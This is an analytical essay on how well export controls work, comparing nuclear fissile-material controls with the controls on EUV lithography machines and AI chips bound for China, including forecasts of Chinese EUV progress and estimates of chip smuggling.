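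Alliances had the clearest effect in Taiwan and South Korea. Both began weapons programmes but stopped under American pressure. Kemp attributes this to their dependence on the United States for security. The same kind of pressure failed against Pakistan and Iran. Technology controls may have given diplomacy more time in Taiwan and South Korea, but the threat of losing an ally ended the programmes.

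The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to separate from controls on material. It had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 today, and Knox and Squassoni report that most observers give it the central role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the treaty depends on IAEA inspectors, whose main job is to account for uranium and plutonium. They can weigh a stock of uranium, seal the container and check it later, which they can't do with a bomb design. Monitoring material is therefore useful even when a state could make its own.

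Civilian nuclear power also has mixed effects. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) accepts that a power programme adds to a country's technical ability, but argues that it also attracts scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. This fits the Japanese case. Centrifuges weaken the argument somewhat, because a centrifuge plant can change purpose quickly. Wood and colleagues point out that a plant built to fuel a single large reactor could switch to producing material for dozens of weapons a year, possibly before other governments had time to react.

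Controls on fissile material were probably most effective against states with strong motives and weak institutions. Libya wanted a shortcut and had to buy nearly everything abroad, which exposed it. In Iraq, the controls made a badly run programme slower and more dependent on a few foreigners. For such countries, getting the material was still the hard part in the 1990s, although Union Carbide had expected thirty years earlier that they would need only eight or nine years to do it.

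The controls only delayed a determined and competent state. Pakistan and North Korea both got the bomb, under governments willing to accept sanctions and poverty to have it.

### Groups that are not states

No group outside a government is known to have made a nuclear weapon. For such groups, fissile material is still the hard part. Kemp thinks a small engineering firm with a few dozen people could manage a centrifuge programme, but a loosely organised terrorist group probably could not, because it would have to stay hidden and keep its specialists together for years.

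Such a group would presumably have to steal or buy the material. In 2006 Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that terrorists could build a crude bomb for about $5.4 million if they could buy the uranium. Selden, of the Nth Country Experiment, also came to think that a technically skilled group with plenty of money could build one. Wellerstein is more doubtful and stresses the gap between a design on paper and a working device.

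Terrorists may also lack interest in building a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites the political scientist John Mueller's claim that al-Qaeda set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly chemical ones. The absence of a terrorist bomb is therefore weaker evidence of good security than it appears. Still, if the optimistic cost estimates are roughly right, locks and guards on existing stocks of fissile material do more to prevent nuclear terrorism than any control on knowledge or equipment.

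### Iran after the bombing

Iran is now the most important test of what controls on fissile material can do against a state that has already learned to make it. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. Over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating.

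The IAEA estimates that when the attack began Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

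A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran seemed to give inspectors a way to return. IAEA head Rafael Grossi indicated in June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran wanted a final deal first, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

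By mid-November the inspectors had still not been back. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran blamed security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

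The enrichment plant at Isfahan may be the greater worry. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, which was among the targets. But the IAEA told its members on 13 November that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

Force has certainly delayed Iran's program and destroyed equipment, but what followed an earlier attack is a reason not to expect much more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq appears to have become more determined, and it moved on to centrifuges that foreign intelligence missed until Iraq declared them after the 1991 war. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, because it had relied on North Korea to supply the reactor. Iran is more like Iraq, since it has made its own centrifuges for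 two decades and many of the people who know how to make them are presumably still alive.

Before June 2025 the IAEA could say how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and where it was. The bombing destroyed expensive plants and ended the inspections that tracked the material. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. If the stock survived, most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done, and Iran could finish in a much smaller plant than the ones it lost.

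## Can a country cut off from EUV machines build its own?

Kemp believes nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge by itself, but nobody claims this about EUV machines. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography for many years but never mastered EUV, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). China has worked seriously on EUV since about 2019, when the ban stopped ASML's first delivery to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. So far it has a prototype that produces EUV light but has not yet made any chips.

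### Inside the machine

An EUV machine fires a carbon dioxide laser at microscopic tin droplets as they cross a vacuum chamber, turning each one into a very hot plasma that gives off EUV light, as Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* explains. The laser hits at least 50,000 droplets a second. A brighter source exposes each wafer faster, so its power largely determines how many wafers the machine can process. ASML's strongest industrial sources deliver 600 watts, and its researchers have reached 1,000. TrendForce (2026) reports that ASML expects output to rise from about 220 wafers an hour to 330 by the end of the decade.

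Mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. The German firm Zeiss makes them only for ASML. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its surface would be off by no more than a tenth of a millimetre, according to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the optics for ASML's newest machine contain about 65,000 parts and take a year to build. Zeiss spent more than 10 million working hours developing these optics, or roughly 5,500 years for one person working full time.

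The mask and the wafer sit on moving tables called stages. The wafer stage must position the wafer to within a nanometre for every exposure, and it checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second. The mask accelerates at a rate that would take it from rest to 100 kilometres an hour in a fraction of a second.

Gilli and colleagues think that making the parts work together is harder than making any one of them. The laser gives off heat and the moving mask causes vibration, yet every other part has to stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom for months without a break. Even passing traffic can disturb the machine. McNerney's model predicts slow progress for such tightly linked designs. An EUV machine has 100,000 components, which together contain about 700,000 parts, and few people understand more than one area. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that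 the people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. Because the knowledge is spread across many people, China can learn only a limited amount by hiring a few engineers or taking a machine apart.

A country that built a perfect copy of an EUV machine would still need other materials and equipment to use it. Chipmakers coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a few Japanese companies supply most of the kind that works with EUV. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies and develops it. Two or three companies make the blank plates for the masks. Suppliers adjust these products to the machine over years, so a newcomer can't simply develop them separately and combine them at the end. Low and colleagues report that Chinese firms have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the photoresist used in older DUV machines. An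 embargo on photoresist could therefore prevent China from making chips with its own EUV machine, even if it had solved every other problem.

The machines also need constant attention. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' factories, and each trains for almost a year before working on a machine alone. One of them found a slight warp in a cooling hose by touch. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

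### How ASML did it

ASML needed about two decades, even with the leading chipmakers on its side. The dates below come mainly from Low and colleagues.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1997 | An American-led industry consortium begins commercial EUV development |
| 1999 | ASML joins |
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
| 2006 | ASML ships its first demonstration machines |
| 2010 | First full prototype of a production machine |
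| 2017 | First model for high-volume production ships |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, use EUV for 7 nm chips on sale |
| 2020 | TSMC uses it for 5 nm chips |

Part of that time went into dead ends, such as ASML's attempt to make the light from liquid xenon before switching to tin. Much of the rest went into making a working machine reliable and fast enough to earn its owner money, the stage at which Nikon and Canon failed. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going. In 2013 ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, and in 2016 it bought nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics.

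Besides money, the chipmakers contributed production testing and engineering expertise. Many faults in a machine show up only when a factory runs thousands of real wafers through it, and it takes experienced process engineers to tell whether the machine or another step caused a bad wafer. The TSMC director in charge of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team".

### What the machines cost

More than a third of the rise in EUV machine prices since 2019 came in 2025. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and its EUV sales rose 39 per cent in 2025, according to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Together with the 2025 sales total, these figures imply an average price of about €190 million in 2024.

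| Machine | Price |
|---|---|
| EUV, average in 2019 | €108 million |
| EUV, average in 2024 | about €190 million |
| EUV, average in 2025 | €242 million |
| Newest type, "high-NA" | $350 million to $380 million (about €295 million to €320 million) |

The high-NA machine has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, so it can print features about 40 per cent smaller. An immersion DUV machine costs nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

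EUV clearly qualifies as an input whose cost does not fall if cost is measured per machine, but less clearly if it is measured per wafer. If a machine's output rises from 220 to 330 wafers an hour, ASML can charge 50 per cent more for it without raising the price per unit of capacity.

China can't buy an EUV machine, but it has the money to develop one. The third phase of its national chip fund, which explicitly targets lithography, has about $48 billion, several times what ASML spent on EUV research. The larger obstacle is China's lack of experience, as with jet engines.

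### What China has built

The most advanced known EUV project is in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype there in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together, while a camera over each desk records their work.

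The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips by December 2025. By August 2026 it still had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team can't get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

Other Chinese groups are working only on the light source, which is one part of an EUV machine. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a 15-watt source and claimed that 90 per cent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's 600-watt sources are 40 times as powerful, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018. If output fell in proportion to power, a machine with Langdao's source would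 process five or six wafers an hour. Langdao's product page lists more than 100 hours of continuous running, or about four days, but a chip factory needs a source that can run for months. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has confirmed that the model on the page was the one exhibited, as EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) points out.

A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has used a different method, based on an electric discharge, to reach about 100 watts, a sixth of what ASML's machines use. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* reports that only one EUV machine with this type of source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011. ASML preferred the more complicated tin method because it gives more power.

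Chinese institutions have reasons to publicise such devices early. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who suspects that China wants to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

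China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines. In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) cited a source who said that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun production. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML sold 131 in 2025. SMIC and other chipmakers were due to receive its first machines for testing.

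Aishengna's machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips in a single exposure and 7 nm chips through multipatterning. The company has not published the machine's speed or accuracy, and there is no public evidence that a factory has used it to make chips for sale. Many of its critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts limited the 2026 target to five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing a related machine that the *Financial Times* compared to an ASML model from 2008.

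Chinese companies have been slower to replace foreign suppliers in lithography than in other chipmaking equipment. They supplied 35 per cent of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers bought in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. Their share passed 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition but was only 18 per cent in lithography, mostly in machines for old generations of chips and for packaging. A government that wanted a lasting control on chipmaking tools was therefore right to begin with lithography.

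### Why the forecasts disagree

In March 2026 Kwon Seok-joon, a chip researcher at Sungkyunkwan University, predicted a "Chinese ASML" within a decade. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026) gave the date as 2030 in its headline. A month later Ahn said China could probably build one working EUV machine, but was unlikely to build one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. Ahn was responding to a supposed Chinese plan to start mass production by 2028. Reuters had reported a much more modest target of making working chips with the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

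The table arranges the main forecasts by what each one predicts.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | Chinese government target | 2028 |
| | People close to the project | 2030 |
| "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis | 2030 |
| EUV machines for high-volume production | Ahn | Probably after 2036 |
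| | Low and colleagues | 2037 to 2044 |
| Any EUV machine of China's own | UBS, a Swiss bank | Probably after 2036 |
| High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | UBS | 2028 to 2031 |
| Immersion DUV machines in large-scale 7 nm production | Low and colleagues | 2032 to 2038 |

Most of these can be true together because "having" EUV is a loose term. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers sold no chips made with EUV until 2019, so an observer could have said the company "had" EUV at any time in those 18 years. "Pre-commercial" is almost as loose, since Low and colleagues note that it fits ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019. Patel would still be right if China's machines entered that phase in 2030 and spent as long in it, which would delay large-scale production until 2043.

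Forecasts about Chinese immersion DUV machines are also easy to confuse because they refer to different milestones. UBS expects China to make the machines in volume within five years. Low and colleagues ask when chipmakers will use them to make 7 nm chips on a large scale, which is harder. A machine that works well at 28 nm would be enough to meet the UBS forecast but not the 7 nm milestone. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed an intermediate target, a trial 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment, under the five-year plan that ends in 2030.

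In 2024 Fouquet put China 10 to 15 years behind, which TrendForce (2025) describes as the lag that the export ban would cause. This often-quoted figure describes a lag and doesn't predict when China will catch up, because a country can stay ten years behind indefinitely if the leader keeps advancing. If China matched ASML's pace, it would reach ASML's 2024 position between 2034 and 2039.

For a government that wants to stop China from making the most advanced chips in volume, large-scale production is the milestone that matters. The EUV ban began in 2019, so if China doesn't reach that milestone until 2037 to 2039, the ban will have had a shelf life of 18 to 20 years against home production. The shelf life would be 11 years if measured to the first working chips in 2030.

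The ban caused most of that delay, because SMIC would otherwise have had its first machine within months. EUV machines are therefore a better test of export controls than jet engines, which China could buy from Russia the whole time. But the ban also helped start China's effort to build its own machines. China launched its recruitment drive for foreign-trained chip experts in 2019, with signing bonuses of at least $420,000.

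### What one precedent can tell

Low and colleagues reach their dates by two methods. The first adds the time the whole industry needed to the year China began. The industry took 23 years, from the consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. China adopted EUV as a goal in 2015 and stepped up its work around 2021, so this method gives 2038 or 2044, depending on which year is taken as the start. The second method matches China's latest machine, the Shenzhen prototype, to the ASML machines it most resembles, the demonstration machines shipped between 2006 and 2008. Those came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips, and adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

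For immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, the first method gives 2032 to 2038 and the second 2033 to 2036.

Both methods use ASML's history, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The second also depends on a judgment of how advanced the Shenzhen prototype is, and no outsider has inspected it. The date moves to 2044 if the machine is closer to ASML's first prototype, from 2001, and to 2035 if it is as good as the full prototype of 2010. UBS compares China with ASML in 2004.

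The ranges also don't allow for China being faster or slower than ASML, because they vary only the starting points. Nikon and Canon tried to build EUV machines too and gave up, so one could just as well say that one company in three succeeded. A reader commenting at the AI Futures Project, which published the forecast, argued that with a single precedent the latest possible date should be "never". That seems too pessimistic for a state with China's money and an existing machine to copy, but a forecaster who ignored the failures would be too confident. Low and colleagues present their dates as a starting point that needs adjusting in both directions.

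### Is it quicker to follow?

China knows that EUV works and that tin is a better fuel than xenon. It can read decades of published research, and it has hackers, former ASML staff and second-hand parts. The people close to the Shenzhen project said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Chinese suppliers also have a more certain customer than ASML's did, because the state wants the machine whatever it costs. Low and colleagues think demand could exceed 100 machines a year. If these advantages halved the 12 to 14 years, large-scale production would begin in 2031 or 2032.

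The record in immersion DUV gives little support for such a large saving. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 20 years after it was founded. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which China set up in 2002 to build DUV machines, had far more to copy but has never sold an immersion machine. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's factory. A company that absorbed some of SMEE's engineers plans to deliver China's first immersion machines in 2026, 24 years after SMEE was set up. The comparison is a little unfair to SMEE because it started from scratch, while ASML inherited research from the Dutch electronics company Philips.

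A better explanation is that for most of those years Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, so they had no reason to settle for SMEE's. The controls changed that. Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up linked to Huawei, was founded in 2022, and three years later SMIC was testing its immersion machine. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which guarantees the toolmakers the factory experience that SMEE lacked. China may therefore catch up faster than its past suggests, as Alfaro and colleagues would predict of a buyer with no good substitute.

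China still has weaker partners than ASML had. Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf led their fields before EUV development began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. A single missing component is enough to hold up the whole machine. SMIC also has less experience making leading-edge chips than TSMC, and export controls on other advanced tools make it harder to test an EUV machine properly.

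ASML keeps improving its machines too. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that by September 2026 a chipmaker had, for the first time, used a high-NA machine for a high-volume logic product. If China matched ASML's 2017 model in the late 2030s, its machine would be at least one generation behind, and probably more. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, doubts that China's machines will compete with ASML's but thinks they could be "good enough for China". Toner's distinction applies here as well, since ASML's improvements protect a lead at the frontier but don't stop China from eventually making chips as advanced as those of 2020.

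China could also try to produce EUV light without tin. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator with a ring 100 to 150 metres around. Gilli and colleagues consider this kind of bet China's most rational option, because ASML's long experience with tin would matter less. But the accelerator would replace only the light source, so China would still need the mirrors, stages and photoresist.

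### Help from AI

Forecasts based on ASML's history don't account for help from modern AI, which ASML didn't have when it built its machine. Low and colleagues expect AI to help in several ways. Coding agents can already work on the millions of lines of software that an EUV machine needs. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, automated laboratories could run the rest faster, and AI systems doing research could learn more from each one. Low and colleagues call the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty.

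At ASML's pace, China would take 12 to 14 years to get from its 2025 prototype to large-scale production. To get there by 2030, it would have to cut that time by about 60 per cent. AI could save that much only if it sped up the physical work as well as the design, software and analysis. If those three tasks took up 40 per cent of the schedule and AI reduced them to nothing, the physical work would still take 7 to 8 years, and large-scale production would begin in 2032 or 2033.

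The 40 per cent is only an illustration, and AI that planned experiments well could shorten the remaining part by reducing the number of experiments needed. But some steps would still be hard to speed up. EUV mirrors take months to make, and a chipmaker has to run a machine for months to find out whether it can go that long without a fault.

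## Can advanced chips be had without EUV machines?

SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022, three years after the EUV ban began. It printed them on immersion DUV machines, which ASML could still sell to most Chinese companies. Most forecasters don't expect China to produce chips in volume on its own EUV machine until long after 2022. China can also buy advanced chips under licence or smuggle them, and its companies can rent chips located in other countries.

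### The price of extra passes

Making a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that a factory without EUV has to print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each. It estimates that Chinese factories therefore need 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC.

Besides using machine time, each pass has to line up with the one before and is another chance to ruin the chip. This lowers the *yield*, the share of dies on a wafer that work (a die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished AI chip may contain several). According to AEI, SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent. Production is also slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that one of Huawei's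 Ascend AI chips takes about eight months from wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes.

Low yields also affect how Huawei designs its chips. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, then

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

so a large die is much more likely to fail than a small one. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Suppose the larger die had a yield of 20 per cent. At the same defect rate, the smaller one would have a yield of 38 per cent. Huawei would get almost twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip would contain 40 per cent less of it. The research group Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, since TSMC reportedly made many of the larger dies and SMIC has to make most of the new ones.

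### What SMIC and Huawei produce in 2026

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The H100 first shipped in 2022. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, with peak speeds in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of low-precision operations a second.

| | Huawei, made by SMIC | Nvidia, made by TSMC |
|---|---|---|
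| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Price of that chip | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |
| Transistors per mm² on the latest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but together they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. A dollar spent on Nvidia's chip also buys about 3.4 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on Huawei's.

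Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and it plans to link 8,192. This takes more electricity, which is less of a problem in China than elsewhere because China is adding power supply quickly. Software is harder to fix. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

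AEI forecasts that China's immersion machines can almost certainly print "millions of high-end logic dies" in 2026. But an Ascend 950 needs two dies, so the 1.6 million dies that AEI gives as Huawei's target would be enough for only 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would require about 3 million dies, some of which may come from Huawei's remaining stock of dies made by TSMC.

Other estimates of Huawei's share are similar or lower. Even with a deliberately generous assumption of two million chips in 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) put Huawei's computing power at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, cited by Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 per cent of US output.

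Lithography is not Huawei's main constraint in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². If only 20 per cent of them worked, 3 million good dies would require about 107,000 wafers, or 9,000 a month. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month this year. SMIC needs some of that capacity for phone chips and other products, but it should have plenty left for Huawei's dies.

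The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Epoch AI estimates that, of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and about 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

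The lack of EUV machines will matter more as China makes more memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, while TSMC is moving to a far denser one. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of logic, but not in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will produce in 2028.

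### How China got the older machines

China bought most of its immersion machines openly. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024 went to Chinese companies. ASML shipped 129 of these machines that year, so the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China bought close to 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and that it has several hundred in total.

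AEI calculates that the machines bought in 2024 could alone process "several million" 7 nm wafers a year, which looks generous. Each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 machines can make about 216 million. If each wafer needed about 100 passes, they could process roughly 2 million wafers, but only if they ran day and night without a fault. The total would be higher if simpler machines printed the less critical layers. But SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026 is only 720,000 advanced wafers a year, which suggests that it also lacks other equipment or the staff to use it.

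The rules allowed these purchases. American and Dutch controls bar the most advanced immersion machines from all of China, but they bar older ones only from named companies. Those companies can keep whatever they bought before the controls began. According to AEI, the Dutch controls on advanced immersion machines came late enough to give Chinese buyers about two years to stockpile.

The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated the five largest makers of chipmaking tools and found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. This was 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the United States introduced its broad controls. The committee also found signs that one American firm, Lam Research, may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that had taken their place. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

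### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

US controls on the chips themselves began in October 2022 and were initially based on a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them before the US government banned them too in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

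Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H200, and China bought about 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025. Together, those chips have the arithmetic speed of only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly, so it is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. As with the old limits on computers, the government chose a measure that left out part of what buyers wanted.

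In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for the H200 case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them.

China itself then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and the first deliveries arrived only in August. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 in arithmetic, so this stock has roughly two thirds as much computing power as Huawei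 will produce all year.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The US government had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

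Smugglers have meanwhile brought in about as much computing power as China has bought legally. ChinaTalk's count, published in spring 2026, covers every route.

| Route | Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
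| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk made a second estimate by working backwards from what Chinese AI models need, and got nearly the same total. The third row overstates what China can make alone, because many of Huawei's earlier chips contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports alone point to nearly 300,000. One discovery can change these estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

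Individual shipments are often small. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth a total of about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of much larger contracts. Both totals are tiny compared with the overall estimates. Either most smuggled chips move in bigger consignments, as the Supermicro case suggests, or investigators see only a small part of the trade.

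Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting capacity in foreign data centres. They already do this in Southeast Asia, where Oracle runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. These centres have newer chips than China can buy, and ChinaTalk describes controls on remote access as weak or non-existent. It doubts that Chinese developers can use the centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. One reader replied that this delay should hardly affect training and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger problem. The reader seems right about the delay, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other. The government that regulates a data centre can order its owner to cut off a customer, a power it doesn't have over smuggled chips.

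### Leaked machines and leaked chips

Nobody has shown that a complete EUV machine has reached China since the ban began. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts the number of exports at zero. Reports emerged in June 2026 that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was concerned that EUV technology might have reached China. ASML categorically denied shipping any EUV machine there, or any component designed specifically for one. According to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026), some people in the industry ridiculed the idea. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs extensive installation and calibration.

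ASML's denial does not cover everything Lutnick might have meant, because parts and know-how leaked to the Shenzhen project, though apparently no whole machines did.

| | EUV machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks to China | No complete machine known | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| Number sold in a year | 48 (ASML, 2025) | 5.9 million (Nvidia, 2026 estimate) |
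| Price | €242 million on average | about $40,000 for a B300 |
| Size | 180 tonnes | small enough to hide in a shipment of servers |
| Help from the maker | Needed to install the machine and keep it running | Useful for repairs in large clusters |

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, and its median estimate implies that roughly 3 per cent of this was smuggled to China. If EUV machines had been smuggled at that rate, about four of the 118 that ASML sold in 2019, 2024 and 2025 would be in China. The small number of machines is therefore probably not the only reason they have been smuggled less than chips.

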